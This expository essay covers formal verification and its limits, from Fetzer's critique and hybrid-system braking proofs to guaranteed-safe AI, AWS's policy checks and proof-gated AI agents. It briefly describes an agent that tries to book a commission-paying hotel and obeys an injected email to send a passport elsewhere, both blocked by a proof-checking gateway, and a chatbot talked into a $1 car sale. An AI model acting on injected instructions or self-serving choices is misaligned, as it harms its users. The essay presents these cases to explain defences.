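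Instead of proving a compiler correct, the seL4 team checks each compiled kernel against the meaning of its C code. For some processors, this has removed the need to assume that the compiler is correct. In 2019 the developers of CakeML, the verified compiler that Candle uses, extended their proofs to cover a simple processor called Silver, as far as its hardware description.

Programmers can also skip the compiler and prove things about machine code directly. The security firm zkSecurity gives an example that adds 256-bit numbers. The specification describes the processor's registers and memory before and after the instructions run, and the proof takes about 20 lines. Larger programs can be hard to verify this way. ImperialViolet describes an attempt to prove that fast assembly code matches Lean functions, which worked only for tiny functions with the available tools, even with help from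 several language models.

Some projects replace a large assumption with a smaller one. Amazon uses SampCert to protect privacy in data analysis by adding random noise to results, and SampCert's developers proved in Lean that the noise has the right distribution. According to Lean's June presentation, a purpose-built translator produces the deployed code without using Lean's compiler, so users have to trust the translator instead.

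Testing can cover assumptions that nobody has proved. Csmith tested CompCert's front end and Gopinathan tested Lean's runtime, and in both cases the proofs helped show where to look. Testing specifications is also fast. Feng and colleagues checked whether each specification accepts a known correct answer and rejects small changes to it. This found 13 of the faults in the VERINA benchmark in nine minutes on an ordinary laptop, while an AI prover that compared specifications formally needed about eight hours. But tests can miss faults in cases they don't include. Feng and colleagues' own system wrote three specifications that wrongly excluded rare cases, and its tests missed all three for this reason.

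Even with a proof, someone still has to decide whether the specification describes what people want, including properties they haven't thought of. A proof can cover a chip's design but not the physical chip, which may have a manufacturing defect or overheat. The assumptions behind a proof can also become false after it is finished. Computer Things gives the example of a program that relies on an outside service, whose owner may change the format of its replies at any time.

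## Claims about the physical world

Every proof about a program assumes that a machine will run the program correctly. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that this assumption defeats the purpose of such proofs. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause a physical machine to do things. People can prove theorems about algorithms, but they can learn how a physical machine behaves only from experience. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

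### The dispute over Fetzer's argument

Fetzer's article infuriated specialists. *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), a letter from ten researchers, called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, because nobody in the field claimed to offer an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare had done so in 1969, when he wrote that one could, in principle, find all the consequences of executing a program from its text by deduction alone. Fetzer contrasted this "absolute" verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract things, with "relative" verification, which applies to machines but is never conclusive.

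The logician Jon Barwise also quoted Hoare's sentence when he reviewed the dispute for mathematicians. A reader, Richard Dudley of MIT, pointed out that Barwise had left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that the missing words don't settle what Hoare meant, because "environment" can mean a program's actual surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, blamed much of the controversy on this kind of ambiguity. People forget the difference between a mathematical model and the thing it models, a mistake he called the Fallacy of Identification. A proof of correctness is about the model. It applies to the machine only if the model fits the machine, and there is usually no way to prove that mathematically. The same is true of all applied mathematics, which still works well enough to predict the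 orbits of satellites. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, since people design computers and understand them well.

Other replies made similar concessions. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and the function it computes is too small to matter, and that verification aims at highly accurate predictions rather than certainty. John Dobson and Brian Randell wrote that a proof rules out only certain kinds of error.

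John McCarthy, who had proposed machine-checked proofs about programs in 1961, gave the most useful reply in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989). He imagines a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification is that the program clears an airplane to land only after it has detected that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. Another specification is that airplanes land safely. That also depends on whether the sensors and radio work, whether pilots obey, and whether any airplanes aren't using the system. Proving it requires a mathematical theory of how pilots and airplanes behave, and the proof applies to real landings only to the extent that the theory is accurate.

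Fetzer's premise therefore still holds, but his pessimism doesn't follow from it. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, writes that the argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of the verified kernel seL4 still test its speed, the code whose correctness the proof assumes, and whether its interface does what they intended. Testing, unlike proof, examines the real machine, but only in a few situations. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, a fault that no test drive would reveal.

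Fetzer's argument also applies to proof checkers, which run on physical machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a disagreement over whether this makes a computer-checked theorem empirical knowledge. Tyler Burge argued that such knowledge can still be *a priori*, because we need experience to obtain the result but not to justify it. A hardware fault could make a sound kernel accept a bad proof, but unlike an airplane landing, the check can be rerun on other computers, which makes a fault very unlikely to be why the proof was accepted.

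### A proof about braking

When a theorem is about the physical world, the reasoning has this form:

```
if the model holds, the property holds       logic can prove this
the model holds here, closely enough         only observation supports this
──────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
the property holds here
```

Suppose a car travels at speed v and its brakes slow it by b meters per second every second. It stops after v/b seconds, and its average speed during that time is v/2, so the stopping distance is v²/(2b). At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with b = 5 m/s², the distance is 400/10 = 40 meters. A controller that starts braking 40 meters from a wall therefore stops the car just in time.

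On a wet road the same brakes might manage only 2.5 m/s²:

| Road | Braking | Distance needed to stop from 20 m/s | Speed after 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5 m/s² | 40 m | 0 |
| Wet | 2.5 m/s² | 80 m | 14.1 m/s |
| Icy | 1 m/s² | 200 m | 17.9 m/s |

The car on the wet road hits the wall at about 51 km/h. The theorem is still true, because it only describes what happens if the brakes achieve 5 m/s², and they didn't. Measuring the road would have revealed the problem, unlike rechecking the proof with a dozen kernels.

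An engineer can weaken the assumption. The same argument shows that a car which brakes at a rate of *at least* b stops within v²/2b, so a proof with b = 2.5 covers both the dry road and the wet one. But the car must then always leave 80 meters, and the proof still doesn't cover ice. Every model leaves something out. Ladkin quotes Smith's argument that this is necessary, because leaving out details is how models capture what different situations have in common.

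### Provers for software that controls machines

A car's computer makes decisions at separate moments, while the car moves continuously. Engineers call such a combination a hybrid system. KeYmaera X, a prover from André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University, extends the methods for ordinary programs to hybrid systems by allowing differential equations as commands. If x is the car's position, m is the position of the wall, and x′ is the rate at which x changes, the claim about braking is roughly:

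```
b > 0  and  v ≥ 0  and  v² ≤ 2b(m − x)
    →   [ x′ = v, v′ = −b, as long as v ≥ 0 ]  x ≤ m
```

The square brackets mean "however long the car follows these equations", so the formula states that a car with enough room never passes the wall. The prover doesn't have to solve the equations. It can use an invariant, as in the proof of the division program, but one that holds throughout continuous motion instead of after each pass through a loop. Here the invariant is that v² + 2bx doesn't change:

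```
rate of change of v² + 2bx   =   2v × v′ + 2b × x′
                             =   2v × (−b) + 2b × v
                             =   0
```

By the starting condition, v² + 2bx is at most 2bm. Since v² + 2bx never changes, this remains true. Since v² can't be negative, 2bx is at most 2bm, so x is at most m.

A real controller also has to decide when to brake. Suppose it decides every 0.1 seconds whether to brake or accelerate at 2 m/s². If it accelerates from 20 m/s, it will cover 2.01 meters before its next decision and then need 40.8 meters to stop from 20.2 m/s, so it may accelerate only if at least 42.8 meters remain. A controller that required only 40 meters could pass many tests and occasionally hit the wall, even on a dry road. Hybrid-system proofs are a good way to catch mistakes like this.

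KeYmaera X has a small kernel of about 1,700 lines, though it relies on outside programs to decide formulas about real numbers. Platzer and colleagues used its predecessor to study ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They proved a theorem giving conditions under which its advice is safe, then compared the theorem with an actual version of the system and found cases where the system's advice conflicted with it. The conflicts arose in a model with idealized pilots and airplanes, but they gave the designers specific cases to examine.

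### Monitoring the model

A proof can't establish that its model fits the physical system, but a program can check for signs of a mismatch while the system runs. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, turns a verified model into a run-time monitor that tests whether the model allows the change between successive sensor readings. ModelPlex also proves that this test is correct, so any change that passes is one the model permits.

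In the braking example, the model predicts that a car braking from 20 m/s will slow to 19.5 m/s after 0.1 seconds. On the wet road it is still moving at 19.75 m/s, so the monitor correctly reports a mismatch. By then the car needs 78 meters to stop and has only 38, so it crashes despite the warning.

A monitor prevents accidents only if it raises the alarm while a safe response is still possible. The car could test its grip with a light touch of the brakes well before it needs them, or keep an 80-meter gap until it has evidence that the road is dry. Each policy needs its own proof, with assumptions about how suddenly the road surface can change. The monitor also depends on the speed sensor, which may read too low if the wheels lock and slide.

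### What a proof about a neural network covers

Many machines now use neural networks to interpret sensor data or choose actions. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so people can prove theorems about it. The usual form is a bound over a set of inputs: for every input in the set X, the output lies in the set Y. Here is a network small enough to check by hand, with one input x between 0 and 1:

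```
h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)
y  = h₁ − h₂
```

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 0.5. A quick method bounds each quantity separately. Since h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at least 0, y is at most 1. This bound is correct but too loose, because it allows for h₁ being 1 while h₂ is 0, which can't happen. Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If x is at most 0.5, then h₂ is 0 and y = x, which is at most 0.5. If x is greater, then y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. To stay practical, verifiers use loose bounds to eliminate most cases and split only where necessary.

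In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford applied such a method to experimental networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved that most of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They could state this property formally because the networks have only five inputs, such as distance and speed, each with a definite physical meaning.

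Nobody has a formula that picks out, from all possible arrays of camera pixels, exactly those that show a pedestrian. A program written to do this would be another pedestrian detector, and people would have to look at pictures to check it. The claim "this network recognizes pedestrians" therefore has no formal statement to prove.

Researchers prove a substitute called local robustness. They take a photograph that a person has labeled "pedestrian" and prove that the network gives the same answer as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than, say, two levels. For a black-and-white picture with a million pixels, this covers about 5 to the power of a million images, far more than anyone could test, but they all look nearly identical to the original. If the pedestrian takes half a step to the left, many pixels change by more than two levels and the theorem no longer applies. Researchers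 can instead prove a claim about every image that a graphics program generates from a range of positions and clothing, but then someone has to check whether the program's pedestrians resemble real ones.

Even a computer's arithmetic can differ from the formal model of it, because computers make rounding errors that some verifiers ignore. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited these errors to construct images that a neural network misclassified, although a verifier had declared the network robust for those images.

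### Proposals to prove AI systems safe

Some researchers want to use proofs against the largest risks from AI. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. A year later David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published a framework they called "guaranteed safe AI". Its parts correspond closely to the braking example:

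| Part | What it does | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world | The equations of motion and the value of b |
| Safety specification | Describes which effects are acceptable | The car never passes the wall |
| Verifier | Produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the model | KeYmaera X |

The AI system that proposes an action can be large and hard to understand, because a "gatekeeper" allows the action only if it comes with a valid proof. Lean users accept proofs from untrusted authors on the same principle. The hoped-for applications include DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that provably works only in a permitted area.

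Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, also proposes using the most powerful networks to discover algorithms and write what they know as formally verified code, which would be deployed instead of the networks. If Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, we would ask him to write the code and then verify it, rather than have him steer the rocket. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can write a larger fraction of what they know as code. The proposal seems plausible for flying a rocket, because engineers can define a correct trajectory, but even a perfectly readable program for recognizing pedestrians would lack a specification to verify it against.

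### Objections and replies

The most detailed critique is *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), which argues that proofs are about symbol systems, so we should expect guarantees only about rough approximations of physical behavior. One of its examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification on the lander's software, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If verification removed all of that risk and no other, the failure rate would fall from about 50% to 40%.

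Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the body's starting state would also be extremely hard. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1,400 terabytes, so at that rate a whole brain would need more than a billion terabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that one verification proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

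Dickson sets a higher standard than a proof has to meet. The braking theorem with b = 2.5 covers a range of behavior wide enough to include what actually happens, without predicting exactly where the car will stop. Specialists call this a sound over-approximation. A DNA synthesizer could likewise refuse every sequence except those on an approved list. Proving that its software obeys the list requires no simulation of human bodies, though biologists still have to decide what goes on the list, and the machine will refuse many harmless orders. A commenter on Dickson's essay complained that the original proposals concerned narrower questions like this one, not whether arbitrary DNA is safe.

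Over-approximation works less well when the danger lies in how people react. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann's defense of the framework, a reader asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. A model that allowed every possible reaction to a message would be sound, but no message could be verified as safe. Ruling out some reactions requires a theory of persuasion that nobody has. For AI systems that talk to people, this is probably the hardest objection to answer.

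Dickson also describes advocates as promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñé replied that this is unfair, because the safety specification can set a limit on the probability of harm instead of forbidding it altogether. That is a real difference, but the probability is calculated inside the model. For the world outside:

```
chance of harm  ≤  chance that the model is wrong  +  chance of harm if the model is right
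```

If a proof limits the last term to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the overall limit is still about 1%. Improving the model would lower that limit far more than improving the proof.

Dickson also objects that, even with a valid proof about a DNA synthesizer, a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine on the bench matches the one described in the proof and has no defects or hidden modifications. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can inspect even less. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require intensive, continuous physical inspections.

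He expected AI to help with proving, but not to transform modeling and measurement until it was superintelligent. He was right about proving, since AI systems now write proofs millions of lines long. His forecast about modeling and measurement is less certain, but an AI system that builds a better model of a virus still needs observations to show that the model is right.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

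The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

The plan has changed twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled a competition to develop specialized AI for the program because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. Ammann (2026) then reported in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's new thesis, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers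 had become less likely. The program, which Ammann now directs and which ends in 2027, aims instead to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

Dalrymple's favorite candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send their data over the internet. A good precedent is HACMS, an earlier American military research program in which verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also announces £22 million for eight projects on proofs about production software and hardware.

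ARIA did not give the critics' objections as its reason for either change, but Dickson would accept the new starting point, since he too expects verified code to be valuable. Physical systems remain a later goal. Ammann describes a design with a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, and a proof about how they behave together. For neural controllers, she wants AI to find certificates, which are functions that serve the same purpose as v² + 2bx in the braking proof. A small program can check them even when nobody could have written them by hand. The thesis also lists Dickson's identity problem among its open questions. A regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question and not another.

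### Physics in Lean

Physicists and chemists have begun to formalize their theories too. This can reveal that a conclusion doesn't follow from a theory's assumptions, but it doesn't test the theory against nature.

A group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, formalized a 1938 theory of how gas molecules settle on a surface in layers. The derivation sums an infinite series, x + x² + x³ + ..., where x is the gas pressure divided by the pressure at which the gas condenses. The sum is finite only if x is less than 1, and Mathlib's theorem about such series requires a proof of that. Without the condition, the theory's formula can give a negative amount of gas. Chemists are unlikely to make this mistake in the laboratory, but a program using the formula might.

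In 2026, Joseph Tooby-Smith, a physicist who leads a Lean library for physics, found a more serious problem, an error in a widely cited 2006 paper on the long-studied theory with two Higgs fields instead of one. The theory makes sense only if its energy has a lower limit. The paper gave a criterion for this, and when Tooby-Smith tried to prove it in Lean, he discovered that it was wrong.

In outline, the energy is V = rJ + r²K, where r measures the strength of the fields, and J and K depend on how the two fields combine. The published criterion requires that K is never negative, and that J is not negative wherever K is 0. This gives V a lower limit for each combination taken separately, but not necessarily one limit for all of them. In a simplified version, let J = −t and K = t⁴, where t labels the combination:

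```
lowest value of  −t × r + t⁴ × r²   =   −1/(4t²)

t = 0.1     →   −25
t = 0.01    →   −2,500
t = 0.001   →   −250,000
```

At t = 0 the energy is 0, so the criterion is satisfied, but as t gets smaller the energy falls without limit. The mistake is a form of putting "for every" and "there is" in the wrong order. Physicists had relied on the result for twenty years, and formalizing the argument in Lean exposed the error without any new measurement. Whether a second Higgs field exists has to be tested at particle colliders.

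## Checking statements made in ordinary language

When a chatbot tells an employee "you qualify for parental leave", the claim depends mostly on written rules, and software can check it by logic. A language model translates the rules, and then the chatbot's answer, into formulas. An SMT solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or does neither.

### One policy, three verdicts

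AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, part of the documentation for a check that Amazon Web Services sells, uses parental leave as its example. Here is a slightly stricter policy: employees get parental leave if they have worked for the company for at least a year and have submitted form HR-101, and not otherwise. In logic:

```
leave  ↔  (months ≥ 12  and  form)
```

The translator splits each answer into a claim and premises, which are the facts the answer takes for granted. The solver then searches for two situations in which the rules and premises hold, one where the claim is false and one where it is true.

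| Answer | Can the claim be false? | Can it be true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You've worked here for 18 months and sent in the form, so you get leave." | No | Yes | Follows ("valid") |
| "You've only worked here for 3 months, but you get leave." | Yes | No | Contradicts the rules ("invalid") |
| "You've worked here for 2 years, so you get leave." | Yes, without the form | Yes, with the form | Open ("satisfiable") |

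The chatbot can use the two situations in the last row to repair its answer. If it adds "provided you have submitted form HR-101", the claim follows. If neither search succeeds, the premises contradict the rules, and AWS reports this separately as "impossible" because every claim would otherwise count as valid.

The words "and not otherwise" are essential. One AWS example gives the policy "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave" and treats leave after three months of service as invalid. Taken literally, the policy doesn't rule out leave for anyone, so the verdict should be "open". Most readers would assume that only employees with a year of service get leave, but the formula has to include that restriction explicitly.

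### From Logic-LM to Amazon's service

Two research systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, used a language model to translate problems into a formal language and a solver to derive the answers. LINC sampled several translations of each problem from one model and took a majority vote on the solver's results. Both systems translated the background facts and the question together, from scratch for each problem.

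*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a service that checks answers against a company's policy. Because a company may get thousands of questions about one policy, the service translates the policy into logic once, separately from the answers, and people can inspect and correct the result. Three language models then independently translate each answer, using the policy's variables. A solver compares the three translations, and by default the service gives a verdict only if they all agree in meaning.

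An and colleagues give an example in which the logic helps. A senior has $35.40 to visit a park. Admission costs $35.75 after the senior discount, a processing fee and tax, so a chatbot answers that the money isn't enough. But the park also sells one-dollar credits for 60 cents, and reduces the discount for anyone who uses them. The solver found that a senior who buys 15 credits pays $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both approved the chatbot's answer, on the assumption that the smaller discount would cancel the benefit of the credits.

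### What "99%" counts

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. A customer could easily conclude that the service recognizes 99 out of 100 correct answers. The 99% in the research paper is a different quantity, which An and colleagues call soundness:

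```
soundness  =  1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)
```

They tested the service on ConditionalQA-logic, a set of 563 questions and answers about policy documents. Of these, 377 answers are correct and 186 are defective. They ran each one three times, which makes 1,689 decisions:

| Method | Defective answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Failed to translate | Soundness |
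|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 5 | 99.4% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 27 | 317 (28.0%) | 1 | 98.4% |
| LINC | 1 | 75 (6.6%) | 696 | 99.9% |
| Logic-LM | 33 | 210 (18.6%) | 1,149 | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 49 | 622 (55.0%) | – | 97.1% |

A program that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and one that approved everything would get 67%, because two-thirds of the answers are correct. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention. They chose it because a company running a chatbot wants to know how often a request leads to a wrong approval. Someone who has just seen the verdict "valid" needs to know how many approved answers are defective, which was 10 of the service's 179, or about one in 18.

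The service withheld approval from 962 correct answers. An and colleagues don't report how many of those it left undecided and how many it rejected. The table shows that, among the older systems, LINC couldn't translate 41% of the answers and Logic-LM couldn't translate 68%, so they left at least those shares undecided.

These results come from policies that no person had corrected. An and colleagues also made the defective answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition, so real chatbot errors may be easier or harder to catch.

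A chatbot can use the solver's feedback to revise an answer that didn't pass. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Each revision also gives a wrong answer another chance to be approved. In a test with 14 questions that the source documents don't answer, the service approved one answer after up to ten revisions, while four other methods approved between 9 and 14.

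### Where the check can fail

According to AWS's *Prove it part 2*, the service "never asserts something it cannot prove". This is compatible with ten wrong approvals, because the service proves statements about formulas. A conclusion that the solver correctly derives from the formulas can still be wrong about the employee or the customer.

**The translation of the question and answer** can be wrong. For example, "Can they take leave?" has no definite meaning until someone knows who "they" are. Requiring three models to agree reduced the wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also nearly halved the number of correct answers approved. This requirement can't catch a misreading that all three models share.

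Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, avoid relying on more language models. Their program derives the possible meanings of a sentence from a hand-built English grammar, then asks a solver whether the model's translation matches any of them. "Every student read a book", for example, has two:

```
for every student there is a book that the student read
there is a book that every student read
```

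If the program can't analyze the sentence fully, it abstains. When Clark and Katz used it to filter translations for reasoning problems, every answer that passed the filter was correct, though this counts only the problems it answered. The program also accepts either reading of an ambiguous sentence, so a match doesn't show which one the speaker meant. Clark and Katz cite audits of translation datasets that found more than one legitimate reading for up to 48% of sentences.

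**The translation of the document** can also be wrong, and one mistake in it can affect every answer. In the park example, the policy applies a 10% tax to the "final expense", which An and colleagues take to be what the visitor spends. If the tax instead applied to the whole admission fee, the visit with 15 credits would cost $35.94. The chatbot would then have been right, as long as credits could cover only half of the fee before tax.

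An and colleagues found a harder case in Ryanair's refund policy. The policy begins with a broad rule that passengers get no refund if the flight operated and they didn't travel, and later lists exceptions, such as being denied boarding. The translator recorded the rule and the exceptions as absolute, so they contradicted each other whenever a passenger was denied boarding, which at least made the mistake visible.

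Several hours of human correction raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. But the test had only 18 wrong answers, so a service that wrongly approved 15% of such answers would still have about a one in twenty chance of approving none of the 18.

**A premise** can be false even when both translations are perfect. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that a student might get approval to submit homework late with a fake doctor's note, if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. Facts can also go out of date. Suppose the leave policy's minimum is a separate entry, and Ana applies:

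| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The minimum service is 12 months | company handbook |
| 2 | Ana has worked here for 14 months | personnel record |
| 3 | Ana has submitted form HR-101 | personnel record |
| 4 | Ana has served at least the minimum | lines 1 and 2, since 14 ≥ 12 |
| 5 | Ana gets parental leave | leave rule, lines 3 and 4 |

If the company raised the minimum to 18 months last week, line 5 is false. Every step is still correct, so solvers and proof checkers would accept the derivation no matter how many were used. AWS's service saves a fixed version of each tested policy, which makes verdicts easier to reproduce, but someone has to replace that version whenever the rules change.

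### Requiring a proof before an agent acts

A wrong answer may do no harm if a person reads it first, but an agent can move money or send documents by itself. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, quoted by Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, said that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. (If the errors are independent, it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.)

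In *Return of the Theorem* (2026), the computer scientist Erik Meijer proposes that an agent's plan should run only after it is proven to follow the rules. He recalls how someone persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a car for $1. Under his proposal, the dealer must first write its business rules in a logical language, and the agent then writes its plan as a small program in the same language. A solver searches the plan for any sale below the dealer's minimum price, and the plan runs only if there is none.

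AWS announced a commercial service of this kind, Greenlight, in December 2026. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that a language model drafts rules from a company's documents and records, and a solver looks for conflicts between the rules. Once people approve the rules, a gateway outside the agent blocks any tool call that violates them. Automated Reasoning checks, by contrast, only report their findings.

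An agent's tool call is already a structured request, such as "refund $80 to customer 4417", so Greenlight doesn't have to translate an answer from English, but the rules and facts can still be wrong. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that AWS describes automated reasoning as proving statements with "100% certainty". In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson points out that if an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the error lies outside the proof. He adds that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right.

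Research proposals differ in how much an agent must prove. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) lets an action run if a solver finds it consistent with a set of safety axioms, which is a weaker requirement than proving it safe. If the description of the current situation omits an important fact, an action can pass because it would be safe if that fact were favorable. In the same way, "you get leave" is consistent with the rules when we don't know whether the employee sent in the form.

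*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a proof that covers every case its model allows. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract that lets the agent spend at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Each tool call must come with a Lean proof that it stays within these limits. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and only then carries out the call.

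The agent first tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. It can't prove that the hotel's rating is high enough, so the Airlock blocks the booking. An email then tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that call too. It doesn't need to detect the agent's motive or recognize the email as an attack. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that these checks can't fix an agreement whose terms are wrong.

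Rules also change while agents are in use. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes Progent, a system that uses an SMT solver to check whether a new policy is stricter than the old one. Progent can adopt a stricter policy automatically, but a more permissive one needs separate approval.

### Vague terms and exceptions nobody listed

The travel contract must also cover whether a hotel suits a family, which no formula can settle. The parties agree on a language model and a prompt, and treat the model's rating as the truth. The proof then establishes only that the model rated the hotel at least 7. Whether the hotel suits the family still depends on how well the model's ratings match their preferences.

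Other terms are harder to replace with a number. An analyst quoted by CBINEWS says a finance department can set a refund limit, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates rules into a logic of events over time, found that the main obstacle to translating driving laws was a lack of vocabulary for the basic conditions. A rule about keeping a safe distance needs a definition of "safe" that accounts for speed, weather and traffic.

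The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that better drafting could never remove this difficulty entirely. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called it the "open texture" of legal language, a term he borrowed from Friedrich Waismann. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it's less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in cases they never considered. If a child brings a toy car to the park, someone has to decide whether keeping the park quiet matters more than letting children enjoy their toys.

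A programmer could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, and a solver could then decide every case. But a ban on vehicles would also cover electric wheelchairs, which the programmer may not have thought about. Hart argued that such a definition makes the choice before we know what the cases are.

Exceptions cause trouble even when the word is clear. An ambulance is certainly a vehicle, and in ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion:

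```
No vehicle may enter.  This is a vehicle.                     →  It may not enter.
No vehicle may enter.  This is a vehicle.  It is an
ambulance, and someone in the park is having a heart attack.  →  It may not enter.
```

Catala, a programming language for statutes, lets a listed exception override a general rule. A ban on vehicles in the park would then allow ambulances if someone had listed them. In a 1958 reply to Hart, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined veterans who want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial, a case few people would have thought to list.

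Supporters of formalization can reply that the original text was already ambiguous, and that a disputed translation at least exposes the disagreement. Another clause in Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours. An and colleagues couldn't tell whether it applies to passengers who eventually traveled:

```
delay ≥ 5 hours                        →  refund
delay ≥ 5 hours  and  did not travel   →  refund
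```

The formulas give different results for someone who waited six hours and then flew, so the airline knows it has to decide that case. When Amazon's service gets conflicting translations of an answer, it likewise shows two of them and a situation in which they differ. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found that translating requirements for medical devices repeatedly exposed ambiguity. NeuroSTAR's developers checked existing benchmarks for ambiguities and inconsistencies and then removed 48% of the data.

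The reply is convincing when the translators disagree and someone with the authority to settle the question sees the disagreement. But if all three models interpret the refund clause the same way without flagging the ambiguity, nobody learns that it could be read differently. Whether delayed passengers get refunds is also a matter of company policy, and a court may later interpret the English sentence differently from the formula.
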